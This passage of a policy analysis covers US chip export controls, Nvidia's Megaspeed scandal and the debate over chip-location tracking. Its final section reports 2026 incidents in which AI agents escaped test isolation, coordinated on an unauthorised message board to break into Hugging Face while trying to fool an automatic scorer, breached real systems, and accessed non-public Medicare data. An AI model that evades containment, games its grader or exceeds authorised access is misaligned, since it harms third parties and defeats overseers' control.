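The relationship matters for policy because it gave a customer under investigation a personal connection to a man who advised Trump and lobbied him to loosen the chip rules. The Information alleged that Alice Huang used the relationship to help Megaspeed obtain $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips for China, well above the purchases in the trade records. Jensen Huang admitted the affair but denied giving her confidential information or believing that she was a spy.

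He resigned on 12 November, after further reports of relationships with Nvidia employees. The chairman, Harvey Jones, said the following week that Nvidia would not rehire him because his conduct had been inconsistent with its code. Nvidia's stated objection was therefore to his personal behaviour, not to the company's record on export controls.

After Trump urged Nvidia's board to reverse its decision, it voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO. Nvidia announced the decision on 23 November, though Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) dates the vote to the day before. The company's shares rose 33 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* (2026). Nvidia said that unnamed senior US officials had given the board reason to be confident that Huang's return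 posed no national security risk. Trump said Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Blanche had made no formal statement, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) noted, and his department had not finished investigating.

House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and he largely said that he did not know or could not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Lawmakers said that Huang had presented Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them the next day that he was not. Teter also said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China but did not get it.

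Tim Scott opened the public Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December by saying "our national security was jeopardized". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports that Huang insisted Nvidia had complied with all US export-control laws and had not knowingly diverted chips. Scott told Nvidia to preserve its records and supported Pete Ricketts' call to subpoena members of its board. Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that she believed Huang had lied to Congress and that she would discuss with other committee members a referral to the Justice Department.

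### Huang's statements about diversion

At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, citing the size of Nvidia's systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip* (2025) quotes him as saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and was fairly easy to keep track of. Some of his later statements were about all of Nvidia's chips and others only about Megaspeed's.

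| Date | Setting | What Huang said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reporters in Taipei | "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" |
| November 2025 | Bloomberg interview | Nvidia had found no diversion and had "chased down every single concern" |
| 29 October 2026 | Bloomberg interview | Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs |
| 1 December 2026 | House interview | Megaspeed had not diverted chips, "to the best of my knowledge" |
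| 3 December 2026 | Senate hearing | "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" |

When Warren confronted Huang with his earlier statements, he answered that Nvidia had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It was not a lie." He may be right about Megaspeed, and nobody has proved otherwise in court. But his 2025 statements covered every customer, and by May 2025 Singapore had charged three men over servers that might contain Nvidia chips, and BIS agents had detained Alan Hao Hsu's H100s in Atlanta. Huang also testified that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He could not recall when he learned of the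 no-sale decision.

Even if the October 2026 claim is right about every deployed GPU, it does not account for chips in boxes, and Huang testified that Megaspeed had kept Nvidia's inspectors away from some of those. The claim and his testimony can both be true only if "deployments" excludes the chips that worried the inspectors.

Huang's argument about weight also looked weaker by the time of the hearing, because the Gigabyte rack that went from Malaysia to Shanghai was probably the kind of system he had called easy to track. In written remarks for the Senate, he said recent reports raised more questions about Megaspeed and that he wanted to "get to the bottom of this" (The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang vows to ‘get to the bottom’ of chip diversion*).

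### Changes at Nvidia

On 17 November, while Huang was away, Nvidia's board set up a committee of independent directors to oversee trade compliance and national security risks. That day the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China.

When Huang returned, Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee. A week later it changed the plan so that the officer would report to Huang as well as to the board. The chief security officer and a new vice-president for global intelligence and national security would also report to Huang. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) cites Reuters as saying that this could raise concerns about concentrated power. The concern seems reasonable, since Huang has a financial interest in sales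 that a compliance officer might have to stop.

On 30 November, the day before the House interview, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips, and would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, mainly as a free tool for managing data centres. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers that reads the GPUs' temperature, power use, faults and configuration, then sends the readings to an Nvidia cloud service where the customer can see all its chips. The program cannot change how the chips run, and Nvidia says the chips contain no remote off-switch. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) links the tool to location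 technology that Reuters described in December 2025, which estimates what country a chip is in from how quickly it communicates with Nvidia's servers.

The service supports Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it offers attestation only for the two newer generations. Readings from Hopper chips would therefore be easier to fake, because the service could not cryptographically confirm which chip produced them. Most of the chips in the US smuggling cases were either Hoppers or A100s, an older model that is not listed as supported.

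In early November, Nvidia already required new Southeast Asian cloud providers to join Fleet Intelligence for official partner status. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. The 30 November announcement makes the tool compulsory for a much larger group. According to the announcement, customers can use the tool to prove their chips' identity and location when BIS audits them.

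Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the 137,000 H100s that SpeedMatrix's spending could have bought. Most operators had presumably joined by choice, which a smuggler would have had no reason to do. The total therefore shows that the software works on a large scale, but not that it catches diversion.

Nvidia has still not disclosed many of the details that would determine how useful the requirement is, including when it starts, which chip generations it covers, what happens to a neocloud that refuses, and exactly how Nvidia will verify location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no enforcement procedures or penalties. Unless Nvidia specifies what happens when a chip stops reporting, a customer could ship the server elsewhere and blame a broken connection.

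The software would have been only partly useful against Megaspeed. It could have shown which chips were running in Malaysia, and if the rest had sent no data for a long time, that would have been a reason to refuse more orders. But it could not have located chips that were still in boxes, and it would not have flagged chips that Alibaba rented in Malaysia, since those would have been where they were supposed to be. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, whereas Hsu and the alleged Florida smugglers obtained chips inside the United States through companies that weren't cloud providers.

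Nvidia can also relax its own policy when scrutiny fades. The Chip Security Act would make verification a legal duty and cover Nvidia's competitors. Depending on the final text, Nvidia might be able to use Fleet Intelligence to comply.

### The affair and the three chip bills

The Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act were all in the Senate manager's amendment by July 2026, more than three months before the New York Times reported the intelligence findings about Alice Huang. The affair therefore cannot explain why senators proposed the bills or put them in the defence package. It might explain why the bills survived the final negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier. The White House still opposed them in August, so they could have failed there too.

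Sponsors of the chip bills used the affair immediately. On 9 November, Jim Banks and Warren cited it in a joint call to pass the AI Overwatch Act, while Ricketts cited Megaspeed in support of the MATCH Act. According to The Korea Times, Bill Foster shared the news of Nvidia's internal investigation and wrote that it was time to get the Chip Security Act "across the finish line". All four already supported the bills, so their statements fit Birkland's finding that an event gives better arguments to people who already want a policy, but do not show that anyone changed their mind.

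Nvidia's change of position is stronger evidence. In 2025 the company led the campaign against GAIN, and an industry group it belongs to called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made tracking compulsory for many of its own customers. It also said it had "confidence in Congress" to set limits on which chips could go to countries of concern, and endorsed "first and best access" for American and allied buyers, as Martin reports. GAIN was based on serving American buyers first, and Banks asked Huang at the hearing why he now supported that idea. Nvidia made the announcement one day before lawmakers were due to question Huang about smuggling, and it is hard to see why it would have done so then without the affair.

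A company can sound cooperative and still lobby privately against a bill. Nvidia's lobbying disclosures for the last quarter of 2026, due in January 2027, should show how much it spent and which bills it lobbied on. If it did lobby against the bills, it seems to have had little effect, because Eastland's sources said they had changed only minimally.

Scott's approval may be another effect. He gave it shortly before a televised hearing where he said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Blocking the chip bills that morning would have been awkward. But he may already have been close to agreeing, since his opening statement also mentioned months of concern about smuggling and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

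The election is the main alternative explanation. Americans voted on 3 November, five days after the October report, so the two effects can't be separated by timing alone. After the Democrats won, opponents could no longer expect to kill the bills by delaying them, because Jeffries and Warren would take over in January. Republicans who expected some version to pass had a reason to finish the one they had helped write.

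But the election gave Democrats no extra votes in December. Republican leaders still controlled the negotiations, and Trump could veto a separate chip bill in 2027 much more easily than a defence bill. Opponents with White House support might still have tried to remove the measures and take their chances the next year, though the election had made that riskier.

The MATCH Act also survived, with a softer clause on servicing equipment, even though it restricts chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron instead of Nvidia's exports. This is rough evidence that broader support for controls on China, or the election, mattered as well as anger at Nvidia, although negotiators may simply have treated the three bills as a package.

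White House help probably mattered too. Officials had added language on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, and a government is less likely to demand the removal of a bill it helped write. Trump had also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwells, which is the bill's main prohibition. But the White House may have begun cooperating because of the scandal or the election, in which case its help was not a separate cause. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI described to Marketplace a possible trade in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. There is no public evidence that anyone agreed to this.

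Two other factors made the bills easier for Nvidia to accept. House drafters had loosened the Chip Security Act well before October, and Nvidia had less business in China to protect. It made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, which was small next to the rise of about $900 billion in its market value on the day Huang returned. It had also told investors to expect no future revenue from China. A ban on selling Blackwells to China would cost Nvidia little in the short term because it already could not sell them there. This helps to explain why the AI Overwatch Act survived, but it does not explain the survival of the Chip Security Act, which would affect exports to many other countries.

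The evidence suggests that the affair helped the bills survive mainly by making it hard for Nvidia to oppose them in public. The bills might have survived without it, given the election and the support they already had. There is little sign that the affair made the Chip Security Act stricter.

### An executive's scandal as a focusing event

The affair meets some of Birkland's criteria better than a smuggling indictment does. It was sudden, extremely unusual, and hard for the public to miss. But the president had known about the intelligence findings for a year, and Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The possible harm was also as diffuse as in the other chip cases.

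The New York Times and Bloomberg had already reported suspicions that Megaspeed might be sending chips to China in 2025, the year negotiators dropped GAIN. The alleged espionage and the personal connection to Nvidia's chief executive were new in the October 2026 report. In Kingdon's terms, the affair changed the politics stream more than the problem stream, because Congress already knew about diversion but the opponents of new controls had now lost much of their credibility.

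A scandal about a person also makes it less clear what needs fixing. Senators asked Huang about chips, his private life, his $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom and his past statements. Some of those problems call for better security briefings or an independent investigation of the government's decisions, and others might lead to a prosecution. Warren told the hearing that the main questions were about the risks Huang had taken with national security, not his relationships, and she wanted every exported chip tagged so officials could tell which country it went to. But Megaspeed's best-documented service to Chinese companies was renting them chips located in other countries, which tagging would not stop.

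The Toshiba scandal of 1987 led Congress to punish the companies that had broken the rules. In 2026, lawmakers angry at Nvidia instead backed three general bills that were already prepared. Having bills ready mattered because the five weeks between the October report and Scott's approval were too short to draft and negotiate a new chip law.

Support that depends on the affair could fade if the investigations clear Megaspeed or drag on. During the hearing, Trump called for a "strong, tough, and concise" investigation and said that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important. Scott promised that the matter would not fade from public view. The day before the hearing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that the administration would investigate how restricted chips reached unauthorised users, according to Voice of America's *Керівник Nvidia відповів на питання сенаторів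 США про свій роман*. Any of these inquiries, or the separate ones in Singapore, Malaysia and California, could put Megaspeed back in the news.

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, it will remain in force even if public anger fades, but Commerce will still have to write the rule that implements it. The June House text would give Commerce up to a year to do so and considerable freedom over how strict to be. Much of the work would therefore fall in late 2027, when the hearings may be largely forgotten but Democratic committee chairs will still be able to summon Commerce officials and ask about their progress.

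## How supporters and opponents of chip tracking read the same cases

The alleged smugglers in the Georgia case never received a chip, because the seller and the chipmaker asked questions about the buyer and the sale fell through. The House Select Committee on China still called the case a "wake-up call" and recommended passing the Chip Security Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026). An opponent could cite the same case as proof that existing checks work. Most of the prosecutions support either reading, because the two camps disagree mainly about matters that indictments don't cover, such as how much smuggling goes undetected and whether foreign customers would accept a tracked chip.

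### The argument for tracking

Supporters' argument about enforcement runs roughly as follows:

1. Smugglers obtain chips by lying about the buyer or the destination.
2. Sellers and BIS rely mostly on paperwork and occasional visits, and a careful liar can get past both.
3. BIS has too few people to visit many more sites.
4. If a chip has to prove where it is, the lie comes to light without an inspector.
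5. Congress should therefore require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips.

FDD Action wrote in March 2026 that BIS could not keep up with the reported scale of smuggling without technological help. In *The Chip Security Act* (2026), GeoComply, which sells location checks, and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, cited three sets of charges from the second half of 2025 as evidence that chips were "still slipping through the cracks". The two organizations admitted that nobody knows the true scale of smuggling. Feith (2026), a former US official, told the Senate Banking Committee that recent smuggling news suggested "vast quantities" of advanced American technology had reached China, and that this called for stronger rules.

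The sponsors made a more modest claim, conceding in a letter that "no tool is foolproof" (Sen. Tom Cotton's office, 2026). Cotton and another lead sponsor sent the letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the day after the Super Micro indictment became public, asking him to start carrying out parts of their bill without waiting for Congress. By then the bill had broader support in the House than FDD Action's list of eight names suggests. GeoComply and the American Security Fund counted 33 House sponsors in February. Without the dates when sponsors were added, it is impossible to tell how many joined after the autumn prosecutions.

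Supporters also argue that tracking would increase exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push other countries toward Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let more chips leak. With tracking, BIS could approve more sales to places like Malaysia and still know where the chips were.

The argument that chip tracking could lead to looser export rules depends on what Commerce would do with the information. Huizenga's amendment, the June 2026 House text, would require Commerce to report any recommendations for looser rules, by country, for chips with a security mechanism, but would not require it to loosen any rules. BIS has linked verification to export approval before, in the National Validated End User scheme, which required that chips' location could be verified. But in May 2025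 the administration was promoting chip sales to the Middle East without tracking, so a lack of verification was not holding exports back then. The argument became stronger in November 2026, when new licensing rules for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries gave exporters restrictions they would like relaxed.

### The argument against a mandate

In July 2025 several trade bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill, Transformer reported. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, has campaigned against it ever since. Their argument can be put this way:

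1. Nobody has shown that location checks work reliably and securely in data centres around the world.
2. A US government mandate would make foreign customers suspicious of American chips, even if the mechanism were harmless.
3. Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as free of tracking, and some customers would switch.
4. BIS could catch more smugglers with more money and staff, without driving customers away.
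5. Congress should therefore fund BIS and have experts study the technology before it requires anything.

ITI's own statements focus on trust. In a September letter, ITI (2025) warned of "tracking-free" Chinese rivals and asked Congress to support a study instead of a mandate. Mike Flynn of ITI repeated the warning before the House committee's vote in March 2026. In his statement, which ran in the trade outlet DQIndia as *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location. He also called allied governments' existing worries about American technology unfounded. He therefore objected more to the impression a mandate would make than to the technology.

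That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the technology as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor in the House, says Nvidia privately told him it was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview in which he recalled the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster has an interest in the story, but it is easy to believe because Nvidia later used Fleet Intelligence on more than 100,000 GPUs.

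The trade bodies also wanted the technology proven on a global scale before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called this a catch-22, since nobody can prove that a system works worldwide without deploying it worldwide. This is a fair reply to the demand as worded, but a pilot in two or three countries with high diversion risk could answer many of the same questions. Those questions remain open despite Fleet Intelligence, because most of its users have presumably joined by choice.

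GeoComply and the American Security Fund cite a precedent from financial sanctions. The US Treasury recommends that online financial services use geolocation data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries, and the government has fined firms billions of dollars for failing to keep such customers out. The precedent shows that a US agency can build location checks into national security rules. It is less useful as evidence about chips, because a bank checks customers when they log in, but a smuggled server may never contact the seller again.

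### What prosecutions can reveal about the scale of smuggling

The US Justice Department announced at least five chip cases in a year. Supporters can take this as a sign that smuggling is growing, while opponents can take it as a sign that investigators are getting better at catching it. The number of cases alone cannot separate the two, because it is the product of several unknown numbers:

cases = smuggling schemes × share detected × share of those prosecuted

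Suppose 100 schemes are under way and investigators detect 2 per cent of them. If every detection leads to charges, there will be two cases. Ten cases the following year could mean that there were 500 schemes and investigators still detected 2 per cent, or that there were still 100 and investigators detected 10 per cent.

The delay between offence and indictment also makes the cases harder to interpret. The Georgia charges of March 2026 concern orders from 2023 and 2024, and the Super Micro charges concern servers bought in 2024 and 2025. A cluster of announcements in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about smuggling in 2026. The cluster may also reflect a decision by prosecutors to give these cases priority.

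Evidence about the detection rate is mixed. BIS has been losing employees since early 2025, which should make it harder to find smugglers. But publicity and the prospect of punishment may have encouraged tip-offs like those that started the Gatekeeper seizures and Singapore's fraud investigation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that the agency catches significant smuggling but fears it is "just the tip of the iceberg". Kessler knows more about the subject than most people, but he was giving an impression, and his agency wants a larger budget.

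The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative, because more careful smugglers would be less likely to be indicted. Hao Global was a dormant company with a fake address, and the alleged Super Micro conspirators peeled off serial numbers in front of a security camera. Supporters therefore cannot assume that undetected schemes are as large as the famous ones, nor can opponents assume that the checks that exposed clumsy smugglers would also expose skilled ones.

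Random checks would give better evidence of how many exported chips go missing than more prosecutions would. If BIS chose 300 exported chips at random and found every one where it belonged, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 had gone missing, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If nine were missing, the best estimate would be 3 per cent. Such a survey needs honest export records and inspectors who test working chips, but it needs no new hardware and could begin before Congress settles the larger argument over chip tracking. Oddly, neither camp has made it a central demand.

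Some cases are more informative than others, even without a figure for the total. The Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai is evidence against the claim that conventional enforcement is enough, and the Georgia case is evidence against the claim that paper checks fail. Operation Gatekeeper fits both accounts because agents stopped much of the planned trade, but only after some chips had reached China.

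### Large networks and new routes

No country has required location checks long enough to show whether they deter smugglers. The checks would probably be most effective against a front company that keeps ordering from the same supplier.

Company-1, the Southeast Asian firm in the Supermicro case, bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years. Suppose Company-1 had been required to have each server send a signal from the right country within 90 days of delivery, and Supermicro had stopped supplying it after the first failure. At a steady rate of orders, Company-1 would have received about $310 million of servers, an eighth of the total. Actual orders were uneven, so the amount could have been larger.

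The smugglers would then need a new front company every few months, with a plausible data centre and a supplier willing to trust it. This would raise their costs and give compliance staff more chances to notice something wrong. It could seriously hinder a network dealing in thousands of servers, but would hardly affect a reseller who moves a few dozen chips and disappears.

Some of the trade would probably move to other channels. Buyers could obtain more chips inside the United States, which the June House text exempts. They could claim that a site has no internet connection and ask for audits instead, or choose older chips that cannot respond reliably to tracking requests. Chinese developers could also rent more computing power abroad, within the limits of the November 2026 rule. These options are all less convenient than ordering from a supplier in Malaysia, so they would be unlikely to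 replace all the trade that tracking stopped.

Repeated pings would also provide checks between inspections. GeoComply and the American Security Fund cite a report in The Information that DeepSeek used chips from foreign data centres that were dismantled and shipped to China after passing inspection. That account is unproven. But if a chip stopped responding a month after an inspection, the missed ping would at least prompt a question, while the next inspection might be a year away.

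### China's summons of Nvidia

The event that most helped opponents of tracking came on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip. The United States had let H20 sales resume shortly before. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator aimed to protect Chinese users' network and data security.

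The regulator published no technical evidence. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), its two main grounds were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". Neither shows that the H20 contained such a feature, even if Nvidia could have built one. Supporters of the Chip Security Act had spent months insisting that the technology was ready, and Beijing could now use that claim against American chips.

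Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Its longer follow-up, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure that hackers or a hostile government could find and use, and that customers would stop trusting American technology once they knew about the switch. Its main historical example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but left the US government a way in. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the government's access damaged confidence in the chip.

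This is a good argument against kill switches, but it applies only weakly to pings. The Clipper Chip let somebody else read a user's messages, and a kill switch lets somebody else stop a user's machine. A chip that responds to a ping by signing a random number gives the verifier neither power. Nvidia's essay allows for such software, since it contrasts hard-wired controls with optional features that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" function. But a legal mandate would take away the user's choice, and so would Nvidia's November 2026 decision to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds.

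On 5 August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, confirmed that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking, according to Taipei Times (2025). He was describing possible future chips, but his comments would have made Nvidia's denial less convincing to Chinese buyers who already suspected the H20. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work.

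Opponents could now cite a real market where Nvidia had apparently lost customers over talk of tracking, though tracking was only one of several causes. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned about backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. Geopolitechs notes that American officials had also caused offence in China by calling the H20 outdated. Beijing had its own reasons to favour Chinese chipmakers, and the tracking bill gave it a convenient justification.

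The summons carried no penalty. Geopolitechs considered a formal cybersecurity review the greater danger, but at the time of the summons Nvidia faced only the possibility of one. When the American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products.

The accusation did little visible damage to the bill in Congress. Jim Banks became a Senate cosponsor six weeks later, and three more senators joined that autumn. ITI used the argument about lost customers in its September letter, but the House committee approved the bill unanimously the following March. American lobbyists may even find it awkward to cite an accusation from Beijing, because supporters can answer that China objects to tracking for the same reason they want it.

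### Does the kill-switch clause settle the matter?

The fear of kill switches had some basis in the bill's history. Shortly before introducing it in 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from booting up. The introduced bill did not require a boot lock, but it would have required Commerce to study ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. House drafters appear to have removed that part of the study in July 2025, two weeks before the summons.

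CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill as "prohibiting" any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The June 2026 House text is weaker because it only leaves such features out of its requirements and does not change Commerce's other powers.

This rule of construction is a fairly complete answer for an American company worried about its legal duties. It does much less to reassure a foreign buyer, who cannot confirm its effect by inspecting a chip. Beijing alleged that Nvidia's chips have a hidden capability, and the fact that American law doesn't require one does not disprove the allegation. Letting outside experts examine the firmware and making the software's code public would be more persuasive than a stronger clause.

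Opponents who say that Congress is legislating before the security work is done have a point about the timetable. The House text explicitly calls for an analysis of new vulnerabilities only in a later study of improved mechanisms, due a year after the deadline for the final rule. However, Commerce must consult cybersecurity experts and could examine the security of the first mechanisms sooner.

ITI's claim about workload verification has held up less well. Flynn wrote in March 2026 that the then-latest version of the bill raised the possibility of requiring it, which would mean reporting to the government what chips were computing. The June text does not mention it. Commerce could still study any other method it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, so a requirement is now less likely but still possible.

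### Costs and lost customers

The published cost estimates come mainly from supporters of tracking. IAPS's upper estimate for running a worldwide network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for the industry and would buy about 45 H100 servers at the price in the Earthmade case. The estimate leaves out the cost of investigating chips that fail to respond and of auditing sites without an internet connection, either of which could exceed the cost of the landmark servers. In these statements, the trade bodies call the requirements costly but give no estimate, and the official analysis would come only after the bill became law.

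Lost sales would be a far larger cost if the opponents are right about them. Their prediction holds only if foreign customers dislike tracking enough to give up better chips and Chinese companies have chips to sell them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that Huawei makes 200,000 AI chips a year, while estimated Chinese demand for the H20 alone is 1.8 million. Transformer reported plans to triple Chinese production in 2026. Even if Huawei tripled its own output, it would make 600,000 chips, a third of the estimated Chinese demand for the H20. Chris McGuire, a former official quoted by FDD Action, estimated that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

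These figures come from advocates and will soon be out of date, but they make a rapid switch by third countries seem unlikely. A slower switch is more plausible, because a government that only wants to run finished models could manage with weaker chips, and DeepSeek has already adapted V4 to Huawei's chips. ITI also points to Chinese telecommunications companies that sell sensitive systems to American partners despite years of warnings from Washington.

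Nvidia's own requirement offers an early test. Moran (2026) reported in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* that when the company announced on 30 November 2026 that foreign neoclouds would have to confirm their chips' locations, shares in two companies likely to be affected, Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius, rose about 9 per cent. Investors evidently did not expect tracking to ruin these companies, but customers may react differently, and other news may have moved the shares. Nvidia's foreign sales in 2027 will be better evidence, though customers may react less strongly to a company's rule than to a government's.

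### Divisions within each camp

Industry has always been divided over the bill. On 18 June 2026 six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of it. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that they called the requirements "technically feasible" and predicted faster export approvals and larger sales. It names three of the six, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, and notes that the signatories would likely benefit from new verification requirements. GeoComply already sells location checks to betting and video-streaming companies, so its experience is relevant to whether the technology works, but its prediction of higher chip sales is hardly more credible than ITI's prediction of lower ones.

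Anthropic's support is harder to explain by a product it hopes to sell. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the AI developer left ITI in September 2026 after the association urged the Armed Services committees to remove all three chip bills from the defence package. ITI replied that its members broadly agreed the bills would undermine American technology. Anthropic does have a different commercial interest, since restrictions on chips for China hinder its Chinese competitors. The split partly follows business models, because export controls take customers away from companies that sell chips and may give an advantage to those that buy them.

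Conservative groups backed the bills more openly than the White House. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that in August 2026 Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation joined American Compass in asking House leaders to keep the bills. The administration gave technical help with the bills but had still not endorsed them in November, according to The Korea Times.

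Supporters of the bill also disagree, though less openly, about how much checking is enough. In a coalition letter of June 2026, FDD Action (2026) backed mandatory location verification and mandatory reporting of possible diversion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promotes the bill's flexibility, including periodic audits for data centres cut off from the internet. GeoComply and the American Security Fund expect audits to remain an option but think location verification would become the main method. Foster's boot lock would have gone further than any of these approaches.

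Accepting audits addresses the opponents' complaint about disconnected sites and probably made the bill easier to pass. But the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show how audits could be fooled. If Commerce lets companies choose the cheapest accepted method, the supporters who wanted proof from the chip itself could end up with a law that relies on visits and signatures, much like the system they wanted to replace.

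## Whether a serious AI incident would bring chip requirements

Smuggling cases and the Megaspeed affair concern who obtains AI chips. An incident in which an AI system itself does serious harm might also create support for chip requirements. This was partially tested in the summer of 2026, when AI models from two American developers broke into other organisations' computers without either company intending it. Congress responded with inquiries and new bills, but hardly any of the response concerned chips.

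### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented attack began during a test of hacking ability. In July, OpenAI set AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, to work on hard cybersecurity problems with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI realized on 20 July that the agents were its own and announced this the next day.

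OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

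The news prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models broke into real systems at three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although one older model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

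The earliest of the three OpenAI breaches became public last. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. It sent the notice to a publicly available email address, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports. The same article reports that OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records.

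These events only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and new, and they suggested that worse could follow. But the known damage was limited, and no community visibly suffered. The public also learned of them in stages, and OpenAI published its full report on Hugging Face almost six weeks after the first disclosure.

### The response in Washington

The companies acted first. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed some training of its most advanced systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review.

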